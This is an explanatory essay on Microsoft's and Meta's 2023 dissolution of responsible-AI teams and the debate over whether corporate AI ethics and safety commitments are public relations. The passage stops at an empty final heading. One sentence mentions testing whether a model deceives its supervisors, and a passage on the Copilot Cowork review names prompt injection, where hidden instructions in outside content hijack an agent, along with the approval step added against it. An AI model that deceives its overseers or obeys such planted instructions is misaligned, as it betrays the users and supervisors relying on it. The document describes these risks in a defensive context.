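# The closure of Microsoft's and Meta's responsible-AI teams in 2023 and the claim that AI safety is public relations

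## What Microsoft and Meta did to their teams in 2023

In 2023 Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, each dissolved a team that worked to foresee and reduce the harm its artificial intelligence (AI) products might do. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team on 6 March. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November and moved the members to other groups. Both companies were hurrying to release products built on generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Critics took the closures as evidence that companies abandon ethical commitments that slow them down against competitors. Some called both the commitments and the industry's talk of AI safety public relations. The companies replied that the work had moved into the teams that build the products.

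Judging between these readings takes some care with the facts, because much of the coverage merged separate teams and separate dates.

### Responsible AI and AI safety

Responsible AI is the work companies do to keep their AI products fair, private, reliable and accountable, including anticipating harm to users and third parties. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes a typical problem, in which an advertising system shows certain job or housing offers to white people but not to minorities. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through dangerous capabilities, misuse or behaviour their makers did not intend. A safety researcher might test whether a model would help a user build a weapon, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it.

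The teams that Microsoft and Meta dissolved worked on responsible AI rather than AI safety. The two fields overlap somewhat, since "reliability and safety" is one of Microsoft's own principles for responsible AI, and journalists often conflated them. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) described Meta's team as one that regulated the "safety" of the company's AI ventures. The article also mentioned the industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed that July to set safety standards. Meta had split up a team best known for its work on bias and transparency, but a reader could easily conclude that the company had shut down its defence against dangerous AI. The event bears on AI safety only indirectly, through what it may reveal about how Meta treats commitments of any kind.

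### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team belonged to Microsoft's Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. The team's leader listed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists among its staff in *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft essay introducing the team's methods. Another body, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's AI principles, but product designers often could not tell what those principles required of them. In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Platformer newsletter report that broke the news of the closure, a former employee said the team showed designers how the principles applied to their work and wrote rules where none existed.

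Much of this work consisted of exercises for product teams. In Judgment Call, a role-playing game, each player imagines being someone affected by a planned product and writes that person's review of it, describing the harm it has done. The game was meant to make designers discuss unwelcome consequences while they could still change the design. The team's leader presented it as practice for the imagination and said it could not replace proper research with users.

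Harms Modeling is based on a method from computer security, in which engineers map the ways an attacker could get into a system before anyone tries. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit, which the company put online for other developers, groups possible harms into four categories: injuries, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and societal structures. Product teams then rate each harm on measures such as severity and likelihood. For a Community Jury, the company brings together people whom a technology will affect to question the product team's experts. A neutral moderator leads the discussion, which lasts at least an hour and a half. These exercises all work by changing what designers know and think about, and none of them includes the power to stop a release.

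In its last year, the team turned to the risks of the OpenAI technology that Microsoft was adopting. The best-documented case is a 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text using OpenAI's DALL-E. The researchers had found that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists as prompts and set up a marketplace to sell an artist's work whenever someone searched for the name. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated, because they doubted that typing a prompt entitled someone to own a near-copy of another person's work.

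Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both statements can be true, since the company may have made changes other than the ones its researchers asked for. The memo listed the damage to Microsoft's brand from artists' complaints alongside the damage to the artists themselves, as might be expected from a team that has to persuade product managers.

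#### From about 30 people to none

Microsoft's team peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and the company moved most of the others to other posts. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the staff that the team was not going away. The remaining members found that they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in a video meeting that the company was eliminating the team.

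Microsoft was then cutting about 10,000 jobs, roughly 5 per cent of its workforce, under a plan it had announced in January. The closure was a very small part of those cuts. It also removed fewer people from the team than the reorganisation the previous October, which had transferred most of them elsewhere before Microsoft announced the job cuts. Platformer does not give the team's size just before the reorganisation, so some of the often-repeated fall "from 30 to seven", which covers two years, may have happened before that October.

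Accounts of the closure soon departed from the original report by Platformer, whose headline referred to "one of" Microsoft's responsible AI teams. Popular Science's headline, *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, omitted that Microsoft had other such teams, although the article mentions that the Office of Responsible AI remained. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, dated the loss of the team to the January announcement of job cuts. Bove added that Microsoft either reassigned or laid off the members, which is correct if the events of October and March are taken together.

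Mackie (2023) wrote in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that the company eliminated the team largely because of pressure from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. This explanation is an inference from a remark Montgomery made in October 2022, five months before the closure, about why most of the staff had to move. Platformer reports no reason that Montgomery gave in March for the closure. The same pressure may well have led to both decisions, and members of the team believed that the leadership had lost interest in their long-term thinking as the race with rivals quickened.

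#### What remained at Microsoft

Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on the risks of AI after the closure, but named only the Office of Responsible AI. The other two were very likely the Aether Committee and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, a group that served the company's engineering teams.

Aether is the oldest of them. *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, says that Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016. The committee draws experts in technology, ethics, law and policy from across the company and recommends policies and practices. It helped to form the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. According to Microsoft, Aether advises the leadership on new questions, while the Office runs governance and public policy across the company. In May 2023, two months after the closure, Microsoft's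 *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) described both as being under a Responsible AI Council chaired by Smith and Scott.

The company therefore kept its rule-makers and advisers but gave up a central team that worked out with designers what a rule meant for a particular product. The difference is one of emphasis, because the Office also works with engineers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes it as a close partner of the product teams that gives guidance on sensitive uses and emerging technology. But the employees who spoke to Platformer saw a gap in this work with product teams, and one said that nobody was now looking at the design of an AI product, and a user's experience of it, as a whole.

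### Meta's teams

Accounts of Meta often conflate three events. The company closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, shrank its Responsible AI team before and during 2023, and broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023.

#### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta), founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its remit was wider than AI. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) described it as covering the company's existing apps and newer technologies such as virtual reality. The team's roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about the harm that new products might cause.

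The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that the company said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the staff, but did not guarantee everyone a new job. Meta was saving money at the time. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its share price had halved since January. Meta closed the team before ChatGPT was released, so the race that followed the release cannot explain the closure. Six months later, Meta told Bove that most of the former members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

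#### The Responsible AI team before the split

Sources disagree about when Facebook's Responsible AI team began, but Hao's investigation for *MIT Technology Review* clears up most of the disagreement. In April 2018, weeks after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, the company's chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to form a group to study the effects of Facebook's algorithms on society. It started with five people under the name Society and AI Lab. In 2020 it merged with a team that worked on data privacy, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI, so either 2018 or 2020 is defensible as the founding year. Two of the company's research managers, Kloumann and Tannen (2021), wrote in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* that Facebook had created the team "several years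 ago". They were evidently counting from the earlier group, since Kloumann had been one of its first members.

The early members hoped to become a central office that would evaluate AI projects and stop those that broke its guidelines, but they did not get that far. Former employees told Hao that work that did not help Facebook grow had trouble getting money or support. In September 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made AI bias the group's top priority, and the group received more staff and funds. Three weeks earlier, Donald Trump had accused the large platforms of bias against conservatives, and Hao concluded that Facebook had wanted protection from that charge and from regulation. The company disputed this and said that it built the team because it was the right thing to do.

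By Hao's account, Meta's responsible-AI team never had a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation, the harm for which outsiders most blamed Facebook. The team worked on fairness and transparency. In January 2023, Meta's review of the previous year's responsible-AI work listed projects such as preventing bias in ad delivery, reconciling fairness measurements with privacy, and giving people more control over what they see (Meta, 2023). Breaking up the team therefore did not remove a check on Meta's most criticised systems.

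Meta's Responsible AI team had begun to lose its independence well before November 2023. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes a mid-2022 reorganisation in which Meta spread its AI groups among its product divisions and placed Responsible AI under a unit called Social Impact. Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who had led the company's AI work since 2018, left that June. In March 2023, Meta told Bove that members of the Responsible AI team now worked more closely with its product groups.

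*Business Insider* reported on the team in October 2023, a month before the split. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* summarises the report, which found that the team had grown from 30 members in 2020 to nearly 40 before shrinking to an estimated 25. Its focus had moved from AI ethics to legal compliance, which one insider described as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti traced that change to 2022 and to Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical leader, and called it reasonable, though not everyone on the team had welcomed it. *Business Insider* also described the team as having little autonomy and having to compete with other groups for resources.

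Benzinga produced its summary partly with AI tools, so the details need some checking. Other sources support two of them. Hao independently reports that the team took its name in 2020, and Meta announced 22 "system cards", public explanations of how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people, which fits Benzinga's figure of more than 20. The headcounts have no such support. They imply that the team lost about 15 people from its peak, more than a third of its members, but they don't show how many Meta dismissed and how many resigned or transferred. Benzinga mentions only "staff reductions" after the team merged with the social impact group.

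#### The split of November 2023

On 18 November 2023, the technology publication The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up what was left of the team. Most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February to build products that produce text and images. The rest would move to the AI infrastructure division, which, according to Verdict, works on the systems and tools for developing and running AI products.

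Reuters covered the story twice within a day and changed its wording after hearing from Meta. In the first version, Kaur relayed The Information's report that Meta was "breaking up" the team and noted that the company had not yet responded. The second, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, included Meta's assurance that these employees would keep working to prevent harm from AI. PYMNTS's *Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties* reports that Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. According to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, Meta spokesman Jon Carvill added that those who joined generative AI would still support responsible AI efforts across the company.

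Newsio's article accurately described the team as "disbanded", since it ceased to exist as a unit. But the word could mislead readers into thinking that the members lost their jobs, especially because the article presented the news in the context of Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency" and its waves of layoffs. None of these reports mentions a dismissal in November or says how many people moved. If *Business Insider*'s October estimate still held, about 25 did.

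## The critics' case that ethics commitments give way to competition

Critics of the closures made two accusations, which need different evidence. The first is that the companies meant what they said about responsible AI but gave way when it slowed them down. To support this, critics have to show that the work once made a difference to products and that commercial pressure then weakened it. The second is that the commitments were public relations from the start, which requires evidence that the work never made much difference and that the companies valued it mainly for appearances.

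The remedies also differ. If sincere commitments give way under pressure, a company might protect them by giving its ethics staff more independence. If the commitments were always public relations, adding staff would only improve the company's image, and any real constraint would have to come from outside the company.

### What the named critics argued

Most of the criticism from named critics dates from March 2023, so it concerns Microsoft and a wider round of job cuts, not Meta's reorganisation that November. Most of it accuses companies of letting their ethics commitments give way to competition.

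Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was the most explicit in crediting Microsoft with sincerity. When Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked her how well the company's arrangements would hold up, she said that she had visited several years earlier, had found ethical principles embedded across the organisation, and believed that Microsoft wanted to be "on the right side this time". But she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Her argument is about organisation more than competition. If she is right, closing the team would weaken Microsoft's commitments even if no executive wanted that.

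Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at the AI company DeepMind, told the Financial Times it was "shocking" how many responsible-AI staff across the industry were losing their jobs when companies arguably needed "more of those teams than ever", according to DataEthics.eu. His complaint makes sense only if the teams did something useful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Josh Simons, a former Facebook researcher, made broadly similar criticisms. In Popular Science, Duri Long, an assistant professor, objected to the timing of Microsoft's decision, which came as the company was putting ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine.

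Hardly any named critic made the stronger accusation against Microsoft or Meta in 2023, that their ethics work had been public relations all along. The subtitle of Techopedia's *Speed Over Safety* describes AI ethics as "becoming a PR exercise" for big technology companies, which implies that it was once something else. For Meta, the nearest thing to evidence is Hao's disputed 2021 conclusion that Facebook expanded its work on AI bias partly to protect itself.

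The plainest statement of the accusation by a named critic is about AI safety at another company, not responsible AI. In 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Khlaaf argued that Anthropic's safety policies had been flawed since the first one because they focused on possible future catastrophes and gave too little attention to the harm that chatbots already do.

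### The pressure at Microsoft

The best evidence that competition played a part is a recording, obtained by Platformer, of an October 2022 meeting about moving most of the Ethics and Society team. John Montgomery said that the pressure from Microsoft's leaders, Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and their successors and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said this pressure was why much of the team would go to other parts of the organisation.

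One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that business issues were at stake, but said that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied, because the pressures had not changed. Montgomery added that the employee did not have the same view of events and could probably be thankful for that. Montgomery described the team as "evolving", but the decision to move most of its staff stood.

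The recording is a rare kind of evidence because a senior manager privately gave the people affected a commercial reason for breaking up most of an ethics team, and had no obvious motive to invent it. But the meeting took place five months before the closure, and in the remarks Platformer published, Montgomery does not say that the team had delayed any product or that its advice was unwelcome. Bove's summary of the recording goes further, reporting that executives had told the team that calls to slow down for ethical reasons "were not appreciated". That is a fair guess at the mood of the meeting, but it does not appear in the published remarks.

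Montgomery was speaking in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and the rush began. Microsoft was trying to use its early access to a promising technology rather than answering a rival's popular chatbot. The sums involved help explain the urgency. Platformer put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $11 billion, and when Microsoft relaunched Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Competition can weaken a commitment through the prospect of gain as much as through the fear of falling behind, and gain seems to have been Microsoft's stronger motive at the time.

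A company might want fewer ethicists for legal reasons as well as for speed. Platformer noted that ethics teams write down risks, and that opposing lawyers may later obtain those documents in a lawsuit. But one Microsoft employee said that closing the team had itself "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

#### The Bing Image Creator memo

Critics can compare the team's advice with what Microsoft did in only one documented case, the team's 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator. According to the employees, Microsoft adopted neither the proposed block on living artists' names nor the proposed marketplace for their work. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

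The researchers also wrote in the memo that few artists were likely to have agreed to the use of their work as training data, and that many probably did not know how easily software could now produce variations on it. Filtering prompts could not solve this problem. In February 2023, after the memo was written, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its images without permission.

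It is harder to show that Microsoft rejected their proposals because of competition. Nobody has reported its reasons. Blocking a list of names is a fairly simple change, and a company in no hurry would have had little reason to refuse it. But a marketplace would have meant a new line of business and agreements with many artists, and Microsoft might have rejected it even without time pressure. The tool launched in the same month as Montgomery's meeting, so haste is a plausible but unproven explanation. Microsoft's reply is also hard to test, because the company did not tell Platformer what it had changed.

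The memo counts against the idea that the team existed for show. It was critical of a product that Microsoft was about to release, and it could do nothing for the company's image while it stayed internal. The team did the work that Microsoft had hired it to do, but it is unclear how much its findings influenced the people who decided when to launch.

### The cuts at Twitter, Twitch and Google

Critics presented Microsoft's closure as part of a pattern, since a single closure might have had causes specific to the company. On 29 March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Twitter had all cut responsible-AI staff. Many of the cuts were already public, as Bove pointed out, but the newspaper brought them together. The report and an open letter published the same day seemed to confirm each other. In the letter, a group of technologists and researchers called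 for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI because, they said, the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race".

The individual cases fit the idea of a race less well. Twitter lost its ethical AI team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. The team had expected this and hurried to publish months of research in the weeks before the takeover. But Musk was shrinking the whole company. Twitter cut more than half of its workforce, and ABC 17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’* lists security, public policy and human rights among the other areas that lost teams. Reports that Musk was recruiting people to build a ChatGPT competitor came months later. He also signed the letter calling for a pause.

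Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, closed a new team that monitored the ethics of its AI work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), former employees said the same layoffs removed about 15 per cent of the staff who watched for abusive or illegal behaviour on the site. That looks like a company saving money on safety work of every kind, including AI ethics.

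Google's case is the least certain. The Financial Times said that the company had cut some responsible-AI jobs but gave no number. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the claims were "inaccurate", that responsible AI remained a top priority and that Google was still investing in the teams. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can invest in a field while cutting some jobs in it, but outsiders cannot tell without figures.

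Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* cites a Financial Times estimate that the cuts to AI ethics staff affected dozens of people, out of the tens of thousands that large technology companies had laid off. This suggests that companies did not single out ethicists for mass dismissal, but the teams were small to begin with. Microsoft eliminated an entire team in March by cutting about seven people. The published totals do not show whether responsible-AI staff lost their jobs at a higher rate than other staff.

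Meyer offered two explanations for Microsoft's cut that also apply to the others. Layoffs were in fashion, which made any role that looked redundant an easy target, and large technology companies had gone back to releasing products fast, competing mainly in AI. Only the second explanation supports the claim about competition in AI. If the first explains most of the cuts, they show that companies rank responsible AI low when money is short, which is a different but also serious criticism. The first explanation fits the cuts at Twitter and Twitch better than the second does. Microsoft remains the strongest case for the second, because a manager there cited the rush to release OpenAI's models.

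### The precedent of Gebru and Mitchell

Critics of the 2023 cuts already had in mind Google's December 2020 split with Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru said Google fired her, while the company said she resigned.

Platformer writes that Google fired Gebru after the publication of a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, while Bove says the firing followed her criticism of Google's stance on diversity. The order of events reconciles the two accounts. The paper, which Bender co-wrote, was not yet out. Gebru's superiors were resisting its publication, and she complained about this in an email to colleagues. In the same email, Fortune (2020) reported, she wrote that there was "zero accountability" at Google for improving its culture.

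Gebru immediately linked the dispute to money. Fortune (2020) quotes her public message to Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, in which she claimed to understand "how much large language models are worth to you now". ChatGPT made their value widely apparent two years later. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Several more leaders left the department afterwards.

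In the Google affair, the company lost a team's leaders after an open conflict over a piece of research. Microsoft's employees had been much more accommodating and, by their own account, generally tried to support product development, but the company still removed their team. This suggests that ethicists do not lose their jobs only for being confrontational.

The affair also did little to help Google's image. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who had written an influential paper with Gebru on racial bias in facial recognition, said that the firing "severely undermines Google's credibility" as a supporter of research on AI ethics. A company that hires independent-minded researchers mainly to improve its reputation takes a considerable risk, because they can damage that reputation more than outsiders can.

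### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Scholars call the stronger of the two accusations "ethics washing", which means displaying ethical commitments for the sake of reputation when those commitments do not constrain decisions. Green (2021), in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, argued that technology companies use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and hold off regulation. Green traced the problem to the usual form of corporate ethics, in which principles are vague and unenforced, attention goes to individual engineers and product design, and the company's own incentives shape what counts as ethical.

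A company can engage in ethics washing even if its staff are sincere. A researcher may work in good faith on a fairer algorithm while the employer cites the research to legislators as a reason not to regulate the industry. Microsoft's team seems to have been entirely sincere, but its exercises for designers could not stop a release, so it fits the half of Green's definition that describes toothless ethics. There is much less evidence for the other half, that the company wanted the team for its reputation.

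Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in the same journal issue, lists practices that invite the charge. Companies hire philosophers but give them little power over policy, or choose employees who will not question how things are done. They fund research on "fair" machine learning and cut funding for research on how algorithms affect society at large. Meta's Responsible AI team partly matches this description because it worked on fairness and had no mandate over recommendation systems.

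Bietti also thinks the critics can go wrong by dismissing ethics and moral philosophy altogether because companies have misused the words, and calls this error ethics bashing. Some critics treat ethics as simply whatever companies do to avoid the law. Others see no difference between a serious moral argument and the office politics of an ethics board.

In 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council on AI. More than 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove one member, an opponent of LGBT rights, and Google dropped the whole council after about a week. The petitioners were making a moral argument themselves, which counts against concluding that corporate ethics is worthless. As Bietti observes, even whether a company may fire a particular researcher is a moral question, so critics need the moral reasoning they dismiss.

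In the case of the 2023 closures, ethics bashing is criticism too imprecise to distinguish sham work from sincere work. A critic who calls all responsible AI public relations treats a page of principles on a website the same as a team that tested an image generator and reported that it copied artists. If such criticism convinces the public that every ethics team is a front, a company gains no credit for keeping a good one and loses little by closing it.

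Ethics washing is difficult to measure. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analysed what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related form, and 11 of those used it once. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of 180. The researchers concluded that there was significant ethics washing and that accountability has to come from outside the company.

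The counts show that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety and risk, and the researchers reasonably worry that this vocabulary favours technical staff over people who study social harm. But OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so it is an odd example of a company making a display of ethics. At most, it could be accused of making a display of safety. Word counts also cannot show whether any commitment constrained a decision. The charge depends on comparing the company's statements with its technical practices, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research.

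### Later uses of the argument

Critics soon extended the argument from responsible AI to AI safety. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

When OpenAI's head of safety systems left in July 2026, the company placed its safety teams under a vice president who was also in charge of research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second such merger in less than two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams each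 cover one kind of risk.

Critics have made the same case about broken promises that didn't involve closing a team. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were now trying to work with the military, although some companies in the industry had once broadly prohibited such work.

The most prominent recent example is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement's main example is Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.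 More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). One of them was Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethical AI team until Musk cut it. The statement's two accusations are in tension, because a company can weaken a pledge only if the pledge had some force.

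## The companies' case that the work moved into product teams

Neither company accepted that it had abandoned its responsible-AI work. Both described an arrangement usually called embedding, which places responsible-AI staff and duties inside the teams that build the products.

### The argument for embedding

A central team tends to see a product late, when its designers have made most of their choices and any change takes time. A specialist who works beside the designers can object to a feature while it is still being designed, and knows the product well enough to suggest an alternative. Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, saw some logic in Meta's decision on similar grounds. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, Kompella said that ethics staff and engineers would come to understand each other's goals, methods and constraints.

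The history of the two teams gives the argument some force, because both had little influence from outside the product teams and so had less to lose by moving into them. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could advise but not block, and by its members' account the company adopted neither of its main proposals for Bing Image Creator. Meta's Responsible AI team had to negotiate at length before anyone carried out its initiatives, according to a *Business Insider* report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

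John Montgomery made this argument briefly when he said the Ethics and Society team was "evolving". Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, made it in full in a post for Microsoft on 1 May 2023. She wrote that "a single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's objectives, and that Microsoft had instead modelled its responsible AI work on how it handles privacy, security and accessibility. A senior leader in each main business group leads this work there, and a network of "champions" with various skills works directly with colleagues.

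Crampton also wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers customers OpenAI's models, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then closed what was left of Ethics and Society, she wrote, based on its experience of which structures work best. Before the closure, Montgomery had privately told staff that the transfers were due to pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The two explanations are compatible, but Crampton gave hers publicly, after the criticism.

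The comparison with security only partly supports Microsoft's case, because security at the company depends on a central team with the authority to enforce rules as well as on work within product teams. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), every product team must map the ways an attacker could harm its product, and central engineering and security teams then check that it has complied. Microsoft also has experts independent of the product team try to break its riskiest generative AI products before release. Kompella likewise advises clients to involve ethics staff in development but to keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, legal and compliance matters.

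Security and privacy also have outside pressure behind them that much of responsible AI lacks. Attackers exploit security flaws, and a privacy failure may break the law, so a product manager has strong reasons to listen to the security or privacy specialist on the team. By contrast, an image generator that imitates a living painter may cause the company no trouble for years.

### What Microsoft's staff numbers can prove

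Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft in May 2023. Of these, 129 worked on it full time, and for the rest it was a core part of a wider job. The closure affected seven people. If all seven had worked full time on responsible AI and Crampton's count excluded them, the full-time group shrank from 136 to 129, or by about 5 per cent. Microsoft was cutting roughly the same share of its whole workforce, so by this measure it did not single out responsible AI.

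The result barely changes if the 129 still included the seven, but it changes a lot if the earlier transfers are counted as losses. The Ethics and Society team had roughly 30 people at its peak, and about 23 of them had left before the final closure. If all 30 had stopped working full time on responsible AI, the loss would be 30 out of 159, or nearly a fifth. That is an upper limit, because Crampton said the members who moved took their expertise with them, and some may well be among the 129.

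The comparison also doesn't account for the kind of work each post involved. A company can cut 5 per cent of a group and lose everyone who does one kind of work. The former employees said this had happened with the people who reviewed a product's design as a whole.

Microsoft's larger figure is harder to interpret because about 220 of the people Crampton counted also had other duties. Their combined work would equal that of 22 full-time employees if each spent a tenth of the working week on responsible AI, or 110 if each spent half. Crampton did not say how much time they spent on it. The company later reported that this "community" had grown from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6 per cent. The growth is consistent with Crampton's promise to invest more in people, but it may not reflect hiring, since the count also rises when an existing engineer or salesperson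 takes on responsible-AI duties.

Membership also does not imply authority. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a chain of responsibility within each division. A corporate vice president answers for the division's compliance, a division lead runs the process, and lead champions keep the teams informed. So the people who make sure a product follows the rules belong to the division that wants to release it. The Responsible AI Council, which oversees them, has the seniority to overrule a division. But Kevin Scott, one of its two chairs, was a source of the pressure for speed that Montgomery described.

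Microsoft's description of this community in 2025 gives no headcount, and neither does the section on people in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Both reports instead state that 99 per cent of employees had completed a conduct course that covers responsible AI. Such courses may spread awareness widely, but the completion rates cannot show whether the specialist staff grew or shrank after 2023.

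### What Microsoft's reviews can prove

Microsoft now discloses more about its responsible-AI work than about the staff who do it. The company's September 2026 report lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements for that release's level of risk.

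A second, smaller group of more than 450 reviews covered what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. A product needs this review if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that seriously affects a person's legal status or opportunities in life, causes significant physical or psychological injury, or restricts human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would need one. Microsoft has handled over 1,900 such cases since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases concerned AI agents and similar systems that act with some autonomy.

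These numbers are substantial, and a company that had given up on responsible AI would have little reason to run so many reviews. But the numbers measure only activity. Microsoft describes the 2,500 in one passage as releases it "assessed" and in another as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. In the report's section on releases, it does not state how many of them the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. Ten reviews a day could mean that Microsoft looks carefully at everything it makes, or that most products pass after a short questionnaire.

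The report's examples are more informative. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for an office worker, went through a sensitive-use review. Microsoft's reviewers and the in-house team that tests its products by attacking them identified the main risks, including that hidden instructions in outside content might hijack the agent. The product team then required the user's approval before the agent sends or alters anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. For its MAI-Image models, which generate pictures, Microsoft made the child-safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. In both cases, responsible AI made the product less convenient to use. But Microsoft chose the examples, and a company would be unlikely to choose one in which the reviewers were overruled.

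MAI-Image-2 now runs in Bing Image Creator, the product in which the Ethics and Society team had considered the imitation of living artists the most urgent problem and written a memo about it in 2022. Microsoft's developers identified explicit violence, nudity and danger to children as the main risks of its image models. Microsoft's account of how it made these models safe does not mention the imitation of living artists, though the company may have dealt with it elsewhere.

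The best evidence that responsible AI at Microsoft survived the closure is the sensitive-use reviews, but the Office of Responsible AI runs these, and it is a central team that Microsoft never embedded in product teams. The reviews therefore count against the charge that Microsoft gave up its commitments, but give much less support to Crampton's claim that embedded staff could replace the team it closed.

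### Meta's explanation in 2023

Meta said less. Its spokesman Jon Carvill promised that the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development", according to IBTimes UK. He did not say what the former members of the Responsible AI team would do in their new groups, or who could overrule a product manager who disagreed with them.

Outside experts supplied most of the possible reasons. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget several that could all be true. Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue, or might have been moving its members to continue the same work elsewhere. It might also have expected new laws in the United States and Europe to make legal compliance more pressing than advice from in-house ethicists. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed to Mark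 Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency" and a return to core products.

Only the redistribution of staff matches Meta's explanation. The revenue motive is close to what the critics alleged, and the legal motive fits *Business Insider*'s report that the team had already shifted from ethics to compliance. Meta did not respond to TechTarget, so these explanations remained informed guesses.

### Meta's risk reviews from 2024 to 2026

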